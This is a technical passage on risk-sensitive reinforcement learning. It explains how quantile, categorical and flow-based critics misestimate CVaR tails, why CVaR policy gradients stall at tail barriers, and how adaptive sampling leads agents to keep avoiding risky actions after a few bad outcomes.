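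Now suppose a critic with 32 quantiles learns a separate distribution for each step, and every backup is exact, as if the agent had unlimited data. At the last step, the target is −100 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The disaster's probability is below the lowest quantile level, so all 32 outputs are 0. At step 99, the target is −100 with probability 0.001, and otherwise it is the critic's prediction for step 100. That prediction omits the disaster at step 100, and the disaster at step 99 is again too rare to change any output, so all outputs are 0. The same happens at every earlier step, so the critic's CVaR at the start of the episode is 0 instead of −100.

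Thirty-two outputs would be enough to give the correct CVaR if the agent trained them on complete returns, because the three lowest would settle at −100. Bootstrapping instead drops the disaster from the estimate at each step, so its probability never accumulates over the episode. Adding quantiles would help, though adding data would not. With 1,000 outputs the lowest level is 0.0005, so one output is at −100 at the last step, and each earlier step adds another. At the start of the episode, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are at −100, close to the true probability of 9.5%. With bootstrapping, any critic with fewer than 500 evenly spaced quantiles misses the disaster completely.

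The derivation uses the exact quantile loss. With the Huber loss and κ = 1, the distant disaster does pull the outputs down, but by at most about 0.06 per backup, so after 100 backups the lowest of the 32 outputs cannot be below about −6.3.

Published theory supports the conclusion that this error is permanent. Rowland and colleagues prove that, with probability one, QTD converges to the fixed points of a procedure that alternates the same two operations, computing the target distribution and keeping only its quantiles. Learning from samples therefore leads to the same wrong answer as the exact backups. QTD can have several fixed points when a range of values qualifies as the same quantile, but each quantile in this example is unique. The proof assumes a discount factor below one, which would slightly reduce the penalty for later disasters, but the critic's estimate would still omit all of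 them.

Dabney and colleagues showed that the combined operation is a contraction, so each backup shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of predictions by at least the factor γ. Repeated backups therefore settle on a stable answer, but that answer can be far from the truth. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) treats the distance between the two as a separate quantity, the fixed-point error.

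Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the quantile representation causes an error of at most 2R/(N(1 − γ)) in the predicted mean, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value and N is the number of quantiles. With R = 100, N = 32 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 625. This exceeds the largest loss in the example, so the bound would hold even if the critic missed the disaster entirely. The authors acknowledge that the bound covers only one application of the quantile projection, not the cumulative effect of many.

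Their own example is much milder. A state leads with equal probability to two others, whose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and between 1/N and 1 + 1/N. Without discounting, the true quantile at the lowest level is 1/N, while the critic learns 1.5/N. This is one of the cases in which a range of values qualifies as the quantile of the critic's target. The range here runs from 0.5/N to 1.5/N, so the critic could also learn 0.5/N and be too low by the same amount.

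### When rounding makes the critic pessimistic

The same limit can exaggerate a disaster. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each output carries 1/N of the probability. The critic therefore gives any event that occupies an output a probability of at least 1/N, which is 0.005 with 200 outputs. If the risky action's disaster has probability 0.003, exact regression puts one output at −100, because 0.003 exceeds the lowest quantile level of 0.0025. The critic's CVaR at α = 0.05 is then −10, while the true value is −6. If the probability were 0.002, the critic's CVaR would be 0 instead of −4.

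Backups can also compound this error. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a 0.003 probability of a disaster that loses 100 points and ends the episode. The first backup puts one of the critic's 200 outputs at −100, and each later backup adds another. At the start of the episode, ten outputs are at −100, which gives disaster a probability of 5% when the true probability is 3%. The critic's 5% CVaR is therefore −100, while the true value is −59. An agent offered a guaranteed return of −80 would overreact by taking it, although the risky course has the better CVaR. Collecting more episodes would not correct this.

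However, the disaster may take a very long time to appear in the critic's output. Its probability exceeds the output's level by only 0.0005, so with a step size of 0.1 the output falls by an average of 0.00005 per sample. At that rate, it would take two million samples to fall from 0 to −100, and until then the critic may be too optimistic. *Near Minimax Rates* points out that changing one quantile can also alter the targets at other states, because those targets contain it.

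Increasing the number of quantiles reduces both kinds of rounding error but requires more data. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for a table with m quantiles and T updates of every state, the largest error in any quantile scales as √(m/T), apart from logarithmic factors. At this rate, going from 32 to 1,000 quantiles requires about 31 times as many updates for the same sampling error.

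### C51 and IQN

C51 learns probabilities instead of quantiles, so it can represent an event with a probability of 0.001. If a target lies between two of its 51 fixed returns, C51 splits the target's probability between them and gives the nearer one the larger share. If the fixed returns run from −100 to 100, they are 4 points apart and include both −100 and 0, so the backups in the 100-step example are exact. C51 then learns a 9.5% probability of disaster and a CVaR of −100. With the limits of −10 and 10 from the Atari experiments, it would learn the correct probability but treat each disaster as a loss of 10.

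Splitting probability between fixed returns preserves the mean but adds spread. Kuang and colleagues observe that designers usually choose a wide interval of returns and that C51 then typically overestimates the variance. This can make a harmless action look dangerous. Suppose an agent loses exactly 0.05 points at each of 100 steps, so its return is always −5. With fixed returns 4 points apart, each backup moves 1.25% of the probability down by 4 points. After 100 backups the mean is still −5, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −16. This error again doesn't depend on the amount of data, but a finer grid would reduce it.

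IQN draws new quantile levels for every update, so it has no fixed lowest level. It can learn about an event of probability 0.001, but only when it draws a level below 0.001. If it draws 32 levels per update, about 3% of updates include such a level. The network also has to represent a jump from −100 to 0 at level 0.001, and it has few examples from which to learn where the jump is.

IQN can behave erratically even if its network is perfect, because it estimates CVaR from only 32 random levels per decision. In the running example, each level has a 2% chance of lying below 0.001 and producing −100. In 52% of decisions none of them does, and the estimated CVaR is 0. In another 34% exactly one does, and the estimate is about −3.1. In the remaining 13% at least two do, so the estimate is −6.25 or lower and the agent chooses the safe action. More training would not remove these switches, because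 they come from random numbers drawn at the moment of choice. Evenly spaced levels would remove them. Only the lowest of 32 such levels, 0.0008, is below 0.001, so the estimate is −3.1 every time and the agent always takes the risky action.

### Sampling error and quantile crossing

Even where a critic has enough outputs, the tail is harder to learn than the middle of the distribution. For n independent samples of a smoothly varying return, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately

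$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_\tau)\approx\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q_\tau)^2}$$

where f is the probability density of returns at the true quantile. The numerator becomes smaller towards the ends of the distribution, but the density usually falls faster. For normal returns, the variance at τ = 0.01 is about nine times that at the median. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use this formula to argue against relying on quantile regression alone for rare disasters, and they model the tail with a generalised Pareto distribution instead.

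In their simulation, each episode has 50 steps, and each step has a 5%, 1% or 0.5% chance of a 100-point penalty. Across 10,000 episodes per setting, more of the returns fell near the most common value as the penalty became rarer, leaving few examples of extreme returns.

Kuang and colleagues split the error in a critic's predicted mean into three parts: the gap between the critic's prediction and its bootstrapped target, the error from learning from sampled transitions instead of the true probabilities, and the error from representing the distribution with a finite number of quantiles. The first two decrease slowly during training, while the third stays constant. Their analysis concerns the mean, but the same distinction applies to CVaR. More data reduces the sampling error, but only a better representation lets the critic capture a disaster too rare for its current quantiles.

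The paper also examines individual quantiles in a six-state chain with one action and a final reward drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. After 10,000 training steps, the outputs matched the true quantiles well around the peaks of the distribution but deviated much more in the tails and other regions of low probability. In a five-state example, two actions have exponentially distributed returns with means of 1.2 and 1. The critic underestimated the better action and overestimated the worse one, so the agent chose wrongly, which the paper attributes to the critic's poor fit to tail events. This example is only indirect evidence about CVaR, because the agent was maximizing the mean and an exponential distribution has its long tail on the side of good returns.

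The correction gives the outputs in the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution less weight when estimating the mean. This makes sense for a risk-neutral agent, because those outputs are the noisiest. A CVaR agent with α = 0.05 cannot do the same, because it needs the lowest of those outputs.

There is also little theory for estimating how large the noise is. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the understanding of sampling variability in learned return quantiles as still limited. A critic's outputs don't show the uncertainty in its estimates either, which is one reason some agents train an ensemble of critics.

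Noise can also put the critic's outputs in the wrong order, an error called quantile crossing. True quantiles never decrease as the level rises, but the quantile loss does not force the output for level 0.02 to stay below the output for level 0.03. In the chain experiment, crossing was more severe where the critic fitted the distribution badly.

Crossing matters for CVaR because the agent can compute it in two ways, and the results can differ only when outputs cross. With 200 outputs and α = 0.05, it can average the outputs for the ten lowest quantile levels or the ten lowest values among all outputs. Suppose every true quantile is 0 and each output has independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0. Over many trials, the outputs for the ten lowest levels average 0, while the ten lowest values average about two standard deviations below 0 because they are the outputs with the largest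 downward errors. The noise in a real network is not independent across outputs, so the size of the effect would differ, but sorting crossed outputs can lower the estimate and never raise it.

Some networks prevent quantiles from crossing by design, but Kuang and colleagues warn that these methods may still place the quantiles too high or too low. They mention a more flexible approach based on splines, which are smooth curves built from joined pieces, but consider it computationally demanding and hard to apply to large tasks.

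### Measured tail errors

Few experiments measure a critic's tail directly. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, using a small problem in which an agent must decide when to replace a machine and aims for the best CVaR at α = 0.1. They compared each critic's learned quantiles with the true ones at the state where the decision occurs, and averaged the absolute error over all quantile levels up to 0.1. They repeated the training six times with different random seeds.

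Three of the critics use flow matching, which moves a random starting number in small steps until it becomes a sample of the return. During training, the new method, FlowIQN, sorts the starting numbers and the target returns and pairs them in order, from lowest to highest. The uncoupled flow is identical except that it pairs them at random. The third, Value Flows, is an earlier method.

| Critic | Tail error | Seeds with the CVaR-optimal policy |
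|---|---|---|
| C51 | 1.3 | 6 of 6 |
| IQN | 5.3 | 6 of 6 |
| FlowIQN | 7.8 to 8.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Value Flows | 8.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Uncoupled flow | 48.1 to 49.4 | 0 of 6 |

IQN's tail error was about four times that of C51, yet both led to the optimal policy with every seed. An agent only needs to rank actions correctly, and a critic can misjudge all their values considerably without changing the ranking. The uncoupled flow's error was large enough to change the policy. The flow pairs starting numbers with returns at random, so the same number can correspond to a good return in one update and a bad one in the next. The network therefore learns something in between and loses the tail. The agent then took too much risk, adopting the risk-neutral policy, whose CVaR is −20.08, compared with −18.50 for the optimum.

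Whether an error changes the decision also depends on the alternatives. In another experiment, Groom and colleagues had the agent choose the action with the better 0.9-quantile, a risk-seeking rule. The risky action had a return distribution with two separate peaks, and the safe action had a higher mean. Using the uncoupled flow, the agent chose correctly in only 12% of states with two integration steps, and in only 57% even with 32 steps. When the two actions had equal means and differed only in their spread, the agent chose correctly in almost every state with the same critic.

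These tests favoured the critics because the researchers could draw many outcomes for the same state and action. A stored dataset usually contains only one reward and one next state for each transition. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that FlowIQN then averages the quantiles of the different next states, which makes the distribution too narrow when outcomes are random. For the risky action in the running example, every learned quantile would be −0.1, and so would the CVaR. QR-DQN and IQN avoid this problem because the quantile loss combines transitions by counting how many targets lie below each output.

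In a larger test, the researchers held a simulated robot's policy fixed and compared each critic's distribution with 200 sampled returns at each of 1,578 state-action pairs. C51 was again the most accurate, with a typical distance of 12.2 from the sampled distribution, compared with 16.7 for IQN and 54.2 for Value Flows. Value Flows still remained competitive when the agents learned their own policies from stored data. The comparison covers the whole distribution, and only ten of every 200 returns fall in the worst 5%, so it cannot measure how well the critics would handle a disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes.

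## Policy updates computed from the worst episodes only

The CVaR policy gradient avoids the representation errors of a distributional critic by updating the policy directly from complete episodes. It uses only the worst α fraction of those episodes, which makes its updates noisy. The agent can also get stuck with a needlessly cautious policy because its best episodes never influence learning, and collecting more episodes doesn't fix this.

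### The update and its baseline

Tamar and colleagues' estimator, GCVaR, averages (R_i − q̂)g_i over the αN worst episodes, where R_i is the return of episode i, q̂ is the sample quantile and g_i is the direction of policy change that would make that episode's actions more probable. The agent can compute g_i without knowing how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters. The factor R_i − q̂ is zero for the episode at the quantile.

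Suppose again that the five lowest of 100 returns are −31, −12, −9, −7 and −6. With α = 0.05, q̂ is −6 and the factors are −25, −6, −3, −1 and 0. The worst episode has 71% of the total weight. If its return had been −81, it would have had 88%.

The formula subtracts the quantile because CVaR averages returns over a tail that always contains exactly a share α of outcomes. If a small policy change raises the probability of some bad return r by δ, the same amount of probability has to leave the tail at its upper edge, where returns equal the quantile q. The tail gains δ × r and loses δ × q, so CVaR changes by δ(r − q)/α. Adding up these changes for all the bad returns gives the formula.

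The ordinary policy gradient can multiply g_i by R_i, or by R_i minus any constant, because g_i averages to zero over all episodes. Over the worst episodes alone, g_i generally does not average to zero, so only subtracting the quantile gives the correct gradient.

Tamar and colleagues illustrate the error with normally distributed returns that have mean θ and standard deviation 1, where the agent controls θ directly and α = 0.5. Raising θ by 0.1 raises every return by 0.1, and the CVaR with it, so the true gradient is always 1. Without the subtraction, the expected gradient is about 1 − 0.8θ. At θ = 3 this is −1.4, and the agent would lower its own returns. Almost all returns are positive at that point, so the uncorrected formula reinforces even the worst of them. (The paper prints the 0.8θ term with the opposite sign. That would put the reversal at negative values of θ, but the error can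 be arbitrarily large either way.)

Even with the subtraction, GCVaR is biased when N is finite, because q̂ is biased. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound. The proof uses the average absolute error of q̂, in which positive and negative errors don't cancel, so the actual bias may be smaller.

Tamar and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge to a local optimum if the step size shrinks and the number of episodes per update keeps growing. One sufficient schedule uses a step size of 1/i and (log i)⁴ episodes at update i, which is about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update. In practice the number often stays fixed, as in their Tetris experiment, which used 1,000 episodes per update.

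### Fewer useful episodes and noisier updates

Greenberg and colleagues use batches of 400 episodes. At most 19 of these affect the policy update at α = 0.05, and at most three at α = 0.01, because the episode at the quantile gets a weight of zero.

How much the noise affects the gradient depends on its size relative to the gradient. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure this by the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the squared size of the true value. They study agents that maximize reward while keeping the tail of a separate cost below a limit. For a CVaR limit, they prove that the relative variance of both the estimated value and its gradient is of order 1/(αN).

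A short calculation shows where the factor α comes from. Suppose the agent knows the true quantile q. Each episode then contributes the vector (R_i − q)g_i if it falls in the tail, which happens with probability α, and nothing otherwise. The relative variance of the gradient is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{K}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

where K is the average squared length of the contributions from tail episodes, divided by the squared length of their average. K is 1 if all these contributions are identical, and it grows when they differ in size or direction.

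With K = 10 and N = 400, the typical error would be 15% of the gradient's length if every episode counted (α = 1). At α = 0.05 it is 71%, and at α = 0.01 it is 158%, so the error is usually larger than the gradient. Tangri and Calliess derive their result assuming that K stays bounded as α shrinks and that no probability lies exactly at the quantile. The risky action in the running example breaks the second assumption. Its 5% quantile is 0, so only the disasters contribute, and the relative variance is of order 1/(0.001N) instead of 1/(0.05N).

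Tangri and Calliess also measured relative variance in a small grid world, where an agent crosses a frozen lake and incurs a cost for each visit to an icy tile. Over 30 random seeds, the relative variance of the estimates of both CVaR and its gradient rose as the tail fraction fell. It did not rise for an alternative limit that uses the mean and variance of the cost over all episodes.

This noise is ordinary sampling error, and more data reduces it. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if an agent could draw all N episodes directly from the tail, the variance of its gradient would fall to at most α times its value under ordinary sampling. At α = 0.05, this reduces variance at least as much as collecting 20 times as many ordinary episodes.

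### Tail barriers

More data doesn't help when the worst returns are all the same. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst β share of its returns are all equal. Suppose a quarter of all episodes return −32, no episode does worse, and α = 0.05. The sample quantile q̂ is then almost certain to be −32. When it is, the factor R_i − q̂ is zero for every episode that returns −32, and the formula leaves out all the better episodes, so the gradient is exactly zero and the policy stops changing.

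The correct gradient here is zero. If a slight change to the policy reduced the share of episodes returning −32 from 25% to 24%, the worst 5% would be as bad as before. The objective is flat around such a policy, so the agent cannot tell which direction leads to improvement.

The agent can escape only when, by chance, a batch contains so few of these episodes that q̂ lies above the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues prove that

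$$P(\text{escape within } n \text{ updates})\ \le\ n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

The exponential term bounds the probability that a single batch contains so few barrier episodes. If the batch contains enough of them, the gradient is zero, so the next batch comes from the same policy and the same bound applies. The probability of escape within n updates is therefore at most n times the bound for one update. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escape within a million updates is below 10⁻⁷.

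The batch size N appears in the exponent with a minus sign, so larger batches make escape less likely. The agent can escape only through sampling error, which larger batches reduce. For the same α and β, the exact binomial probability that q̂ lies above the barrier is about 1 in 7,000 per update with 40 episodes per batch, and about 1 in 57 million with 100.

Many neural-network optimisers use momentum, so they continue partly in the direction of earlier updates even when the current gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues used one of these, Adam, in their maze experiment, but its momentum did not carry the policy past the barrier. They point out that the momentum comes from the same updates that led the policy to the barrier.

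### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues call the wider problem blindness to success. It occurs when the sample α-quantile stays at or below the initial β-quantile of returns throughout a series of updates, where β is larger than α. Episodes with returns above that initial β-quantile then have no effect on the policy during those updates.

A CVaR policy gradient nearly always excludes high-return episodes. It can still improve the policy by making the worst outcomes less common, and this may be enough to reach a good policy. A tail barrier prevents this improvement because all outcomes in the tail are equally bad.

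Blindness to success therefore comes from how episodes are selected. Increasing N reduces sampling noise, but keeping only the worst α share of episodes excludes the same kinds of success whether the batch has 400 episodes or 400,000.

The running example has a similar problem. Suppose one parameter controls p, the probability that the agent takes the risky action. The agent's return is then −100 with probability 0.001p, −5 with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise.

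| Probability of the risky action | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −5.95 |
| 0.951 | −6.80 |
| 0.97 | −4.94 |
| 1 | −2 |

Always taking the risky action gives the best CVaR, −2, and always taking the safe action gives −5, but most policies in between are worse than both. As long as at least about 5% of episodes return −5, the tail contains only these episodes and the occasional disaster, never the episodes in which the risky action returns 0. At p = 0.5, a batch of 400 episodes contains no disaster 82% of the time. The 20 worst returns are then all −5 and the gradient is zero. In the remaining batches, the update makes the risky action less probable. A batch is unlikely to make it more probable, so an agent that starts well below p = 0.951 drifts towards the safe action.

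The exact gradient points the same way, so even unlimited episodes would give the same result. The agent avoids the risky action more than the CVaR-optimal policy would because it has reached a local optimum of the true objective, not because it has misestimated the tail. An agent that estimated the CVaR of each action separately and compared the two would avoid this problem, because with enough data it would find −2 and −5.

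The convergence proof of Tamar and colleagues does not rule out such outcomes, because it guarantees only a local optimum. It also assumes continuous returns, which excludes tail barriers. For tasks with discrete rewards, they suggest adding very small noise to the return so that the theory applies. At a tail barrier, however, returns within the tail would differ only because of this noise, so the gradient would be proportional to the size of the noise. Noise too small to affect the objective would produce an equally small gradient, although an optimiser that rescales gradients might still be able to use it.

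Tamar and colleagues had no trouble with discrete rewards in Tetris. They used α = 0.05 and gave 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once. The agent raised its CVaR but lowered its mean score, and it learned to avoid deep gaps in the stack, which earn many points when the right piece arrives but make the stack dangerously high. Two features probably helped. Total scores can take many different values, so the 50 worst of 1,000 games are unlikely to all have the same score. The agent also started from a policy that ordinary policy-gradient training had already improved. Such a start would also help in the running example, because the risky action has the better mean and risk-neutral training would bring p close to one.

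### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues compared GCVaR with a risk-neutral policy gradient and with their own method, CeSoR. CeSoR starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst α fraction, while sampling dangerous conditions more often.

The first test used the maze in which a short path runs through a zone that is sometimes guarded. The agent starts at a random point in the lower left of the maze and earns 16 points for reaching the target. If it reaches neither the target nor a guard, it receives the maximum step penalty, and its return is exactly −32. The researchers set α = 0.05 and trained each policy-gradient agent for 250 updates. They also tested three versions of QR-DQN, the distributional critic with fixed quantile levels.

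| Method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR only when choosing actions after training | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and afterwards | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The risk-neutral policy gradient took the short path and sometimes incurred a large penalty from the guard, which gave it a CVaR of −63. GCVaR avoided the guarded zone but never reached the target. Its CVaR of −32 was still much better than the policy gradient's, so avoiding the zone did serve its objective. CeSoR avoided the guard and still reached the target by taking the long path, with a CVaR of −7. Because GCVaR never reached the target, its CVaR was 25 points lower than CeSoR's and its mean return was 34 points lower.

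At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. GCVaR learned to avoid the short path, and by about the 15th batch the share of long-path episodes had risen to as much as 50%. No long-path episode was ever among the worst 5% of its batch, so none affected the policy. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches were all episodes that reached neither target nor guard. These all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. The remaining changes in the policy came mostly from Adam's momentum. At one point as many as 90% of episodes returned −32, a tail barrier far wider than α.

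This agent had found the best strategy by chance and used it in up to half of its episodes but still failed to learn it, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. Tests of CeSoR's two components support this conclusion. With only the extra sampling of dangerous conditions, the agent was as blind to success as GCVaR. With only the gradual narrowing to the worst episodes, the long-path episodes did reach the optimiser, but training with a larger tail fraction had made the agent less risk-averse, and it preferred the short path. By the time the tail fraction was small enough to discourage this, the agent no longer tried the long path and so could not learn it.

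Greenberg and colleagues argue that standard adjustments would not fix GCVaR either. Starting from a risk-neutral policy encourages the short path, which here has the better mean return but the worse CVaR. Their theorem shows that larger batches would not solve the problem.

The results for QR-DQN are harder to interpret. One version used CVaR only after training. It chose actions using return distributions that assumed risk-neutral behaviour later in the episode, so its predictions were wrong as soon as it behaved differently. Greenberg and colleagues describe the resulting policy as noisy and apparently meaningless. The other version also used CVaR during training and scored the same as GCVaR. They attribute its scores, like GCVaR's, to blindness to success, since it still chose actions based on the lowest returns.

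But their theorem covers only policy gradients, and a critic also learns from good episodes. A critic that has seen the long path often enough can assign it a good return. The failure could also come from too little exploration, or from choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step, which can miss the optimal policy even with an exact critic. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

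### Server allocation and driving

In the second experiment of Greenberg and colleagues, the agent rents servers to handle user requests for one hour. Three requests arrive per second on average, and each takes about a second to serve. Once a minute, the agent can add or remove one server, keeping the total between three and ten. A new server takes two minutes to start. The agent is penalized for every second that a server runs and every second that a request waits. In about one episode in 72, a sudden peak doubles the request rate, which then falls back over several minutes. The tail fraction is 0.01.

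GCVaR kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when a peak arrived, while the risk-neutral agent normally ran four. CeSoR's mean cost was 33% lower than GCVaR's and 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's. Most of the difference from GCVaR came from server rental, since eight servers cost 57,600 points per hour and five cost 36,000.

CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was also 17% lower than GCVaR's and 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's. CeSoR did better than GCVaR both in episodes with a peak and in those without one. Keeping eight servers at all times was therefore more cautious than GCVaR's objective required.

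In the driving task, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. The leader chooses a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. The agent sees the leader's position with a delay of 0.7 seconds. It loses points for collisions, falling too far behind and leaving the leader's lane, among other things. The tail fraction was again 0.01, and each agent trained for 500 updates.

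The risk-neutral agent followed closely and had occasional accidents. GCVaR kept too great a distance, and the resulting penalties made its CVaR worse than that of the risk-neutral agent, which did not optimize CVaR. CeSoR's following distance was between those of the other two agents. It avoided the accidents, used the accelerator and brake less often, and reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines.

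The cause of the excessive caution is less clear in these two tasks than in the maze. Waiting times and distances vary continuously, so the worst returns are unlikely to have all been exactly equal. With 400 episodes and α = 0.01, at most three episodes influenced each GCVaR update, and sampling noise alone could have produced a poor policy. In both tasks, removing either component of CeSoR worsened its mean and CVaR, which suggests that the shortage of tail episodes and the neglect of successful ones both mattered.

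The published results also don't show how often GCVaR fails, because the distributions and confidence intervals measure variation between episodes, not between repeated training runs. This matters less for the maze, since the theorem shows that escape from a wide tail barrier is extremely unlikely in any run. For server allocation and driving, another random seed might have produced a different policy.

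### Related results from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 experiments by Tangri and Calliess include two methods that use CVaR, but neither is GCVaR. Both maximize the mean reward and use CVaR only to limit a separate cost, so successful episodes continue to influence the policy. The researchers aimed to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit at or below 2% and trained every method with 30 random seeds on three tasks. The table shows the average probability of exceeding the limit in the second half of training.

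| Task | CPPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking robot with a limited battery | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Navigation around hazards | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Frozen lake | 35.4% | 2.0% |

Where these methods missed the target, they were not cautious enough. On the frozen lake, CPPO exceeded the limit even more often than an agent with no limit (30.8%). With the walking robot, it was unsafe and earned a reward of only 48. The proposed method, which uses the mean and variance of the cost, earned 81 and exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of episodes. The methods differ in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of noisy tail estimates, but they do show that learning from a small tail doesn't always lead to excessive avoidance.

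Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, study objectives that combine the mean return with a penalty for its spread. One penalty is the CVaR deviation, the distance from the mean down to the CVaR. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the objective becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$$

The gradient of the combined mean and CVaR objective contains the GCVaR formula, but when λ is below one it also contains an ordinary policy gradient that uses every episode, so a tail barrier no longer makes the whole gradient vanish. Luo and colleagues report that this objective performed consistently across their tasks, with high returns and risk-averse policies. That result fits the explanation that blindness to success caused GCVaR's failure in the maze, but it doesn't test the explanation directly, because adding the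 mean also changes which policy is optimal.

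## How a few bad samples lead to lasting avoidance

An agent learns about an action mainly by taking it. If bad luck makes an action look worse than it is, the agent stops taking it and no longer collects the returns that would correct the estimate. The agent keeps taking actions it overestimates, so later returns bring those estimates down. Pessimistic errors therefore last longer than optimistic ones, even though the sample CVaR of a fixed policy tends to be optimistic.

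### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this loop in people and organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. Such learners can appear risk-averse without preferring safety.

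Sampling an alternative less after bad payoffs, without abandoning it, can be enough to make a learner underestimate it on average. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise, it draws only one more. It then averages all the payoffs. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 because ten new payoffs dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

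Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any payoff distribution if learners take a larger second sample when the first looks better. The same holds for learners that move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, as many reinforcement learning agents do. Learners that apply Bayes' rule correctly are unbiased on average over their prior. But when the prior and the payoffs are both normal, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean.

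The effect also appears in standard learning algorithms. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that when an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, common selection rules bias each option's sample average downwards. In its simulations, an option whose sample average was far too low at step 100 tended to receive fewer samples afterwards, even with lil' UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often.

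*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that this result applies only to a fixed option at a fixed time. If the agent stops sampling when an option looks good, or reports the option that looks best, the bias can be positive. An agent can therefore overestimate the action it prefers while underestimating actions it has abandoned.

These studies concern averages, but they bear on CVaR in the running example because the risky action's sample CVaR is exactly 20 times its sample mean as long as disasters make up less than 5% of the tries. Suppose the agent tries the risky action 100 times, then 900 more times if it has seen no disaster but only 100 more if it has. Its final CVaR estimate averages −2.7, while the true value is −2. When the first 100 tries include a disaster, the final estimate averages −11.5.

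### How often the agent abandons the better action

In the running example, an agent that settles on the safe action (CVaR −5) gives up the better, risky action (CVaR −2). Suppose an agent estimates CVaR separately from each batch of 100 tries and permanently abandons the risky action after one bad batch. A single disaster lowers a batch's estimate to −20, so the probability that the agent abandons the action within 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tries grows.

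Pooling all the data helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent starts with the risky action and compares the two actions after every episode, using all its data. One disaster in N tries gives an estimate of −2,000/N (or −100 if N is below 20). This is worse than −5 if N is below 400, so the agent abandons the action if the first disaster comes before episode 400, which has a 33% probability.

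If the disaster comes at episode 200, for instance, the estimate drops from 0 to −10. Another 201 tries without a disaster would bring the estimate back above −5, and the chance of 201 such tries in a row is 82%. But the agent makes no more tries, so the estimate stays at −10.

An agent that passes episode 400 can still abandon the action later, if the second disaster comes before episode 800, or the third before episode 1,200, and so on. The total probability of abandonment is 40%, by a standard result on random walks. In this example, it equals the ratio of the two true CVaRs, 2/5. For an agent that compares means, the corresponding ratio is 0.1/5, or 2%. CVaR with α = 0.05 gives each disaster 20 times as much weight as the mean does, so the agent is 20 times as likely to abandon the better action.

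| Probability of disaster | True CVaR of risky action | Better action | Separate batches: abandons within 1,000 episodes | Pooled data: ever abandons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −1 | risky | 39% | 20% |
| 0.001 | −2 | risky | 63% | 40% |
| 0.002 | −4 | risky | 86% | 80% |
| 0.01 | −20 | safe | over 99% | 100% |

Agents that never abandon the risky action eventually estimate its CVaR at close to −2. The others keep whatever estimate made them stop, which is always below −5 and can be as low as −100. The average final estimate across all the agents that pool their data is about −9. The estimator has no pessimistic bias, so this pessimism comes entirely from the rule for when to stop sampling.

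Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, but makes learners more likely to persist with poor alternatives. Suppose the agent tries the risky action 1,000 times before deciding whether to abandon it. It then abandons the action only if it has seen at least three disasters, which has a probability of 8%. But if the true probability of disaster were 0.01, those 1,000 tries would bring ten disasters on average.

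### When the first estimate is too optimistic

With a disaster probability of 0.01, the risky action's true CVaR is −20, and the agent should avoid it under its objective. But 37% of batches of 100 contain no disaster, and after such a batch the agent estimates the CVaR as 0 and keeps taking the action.

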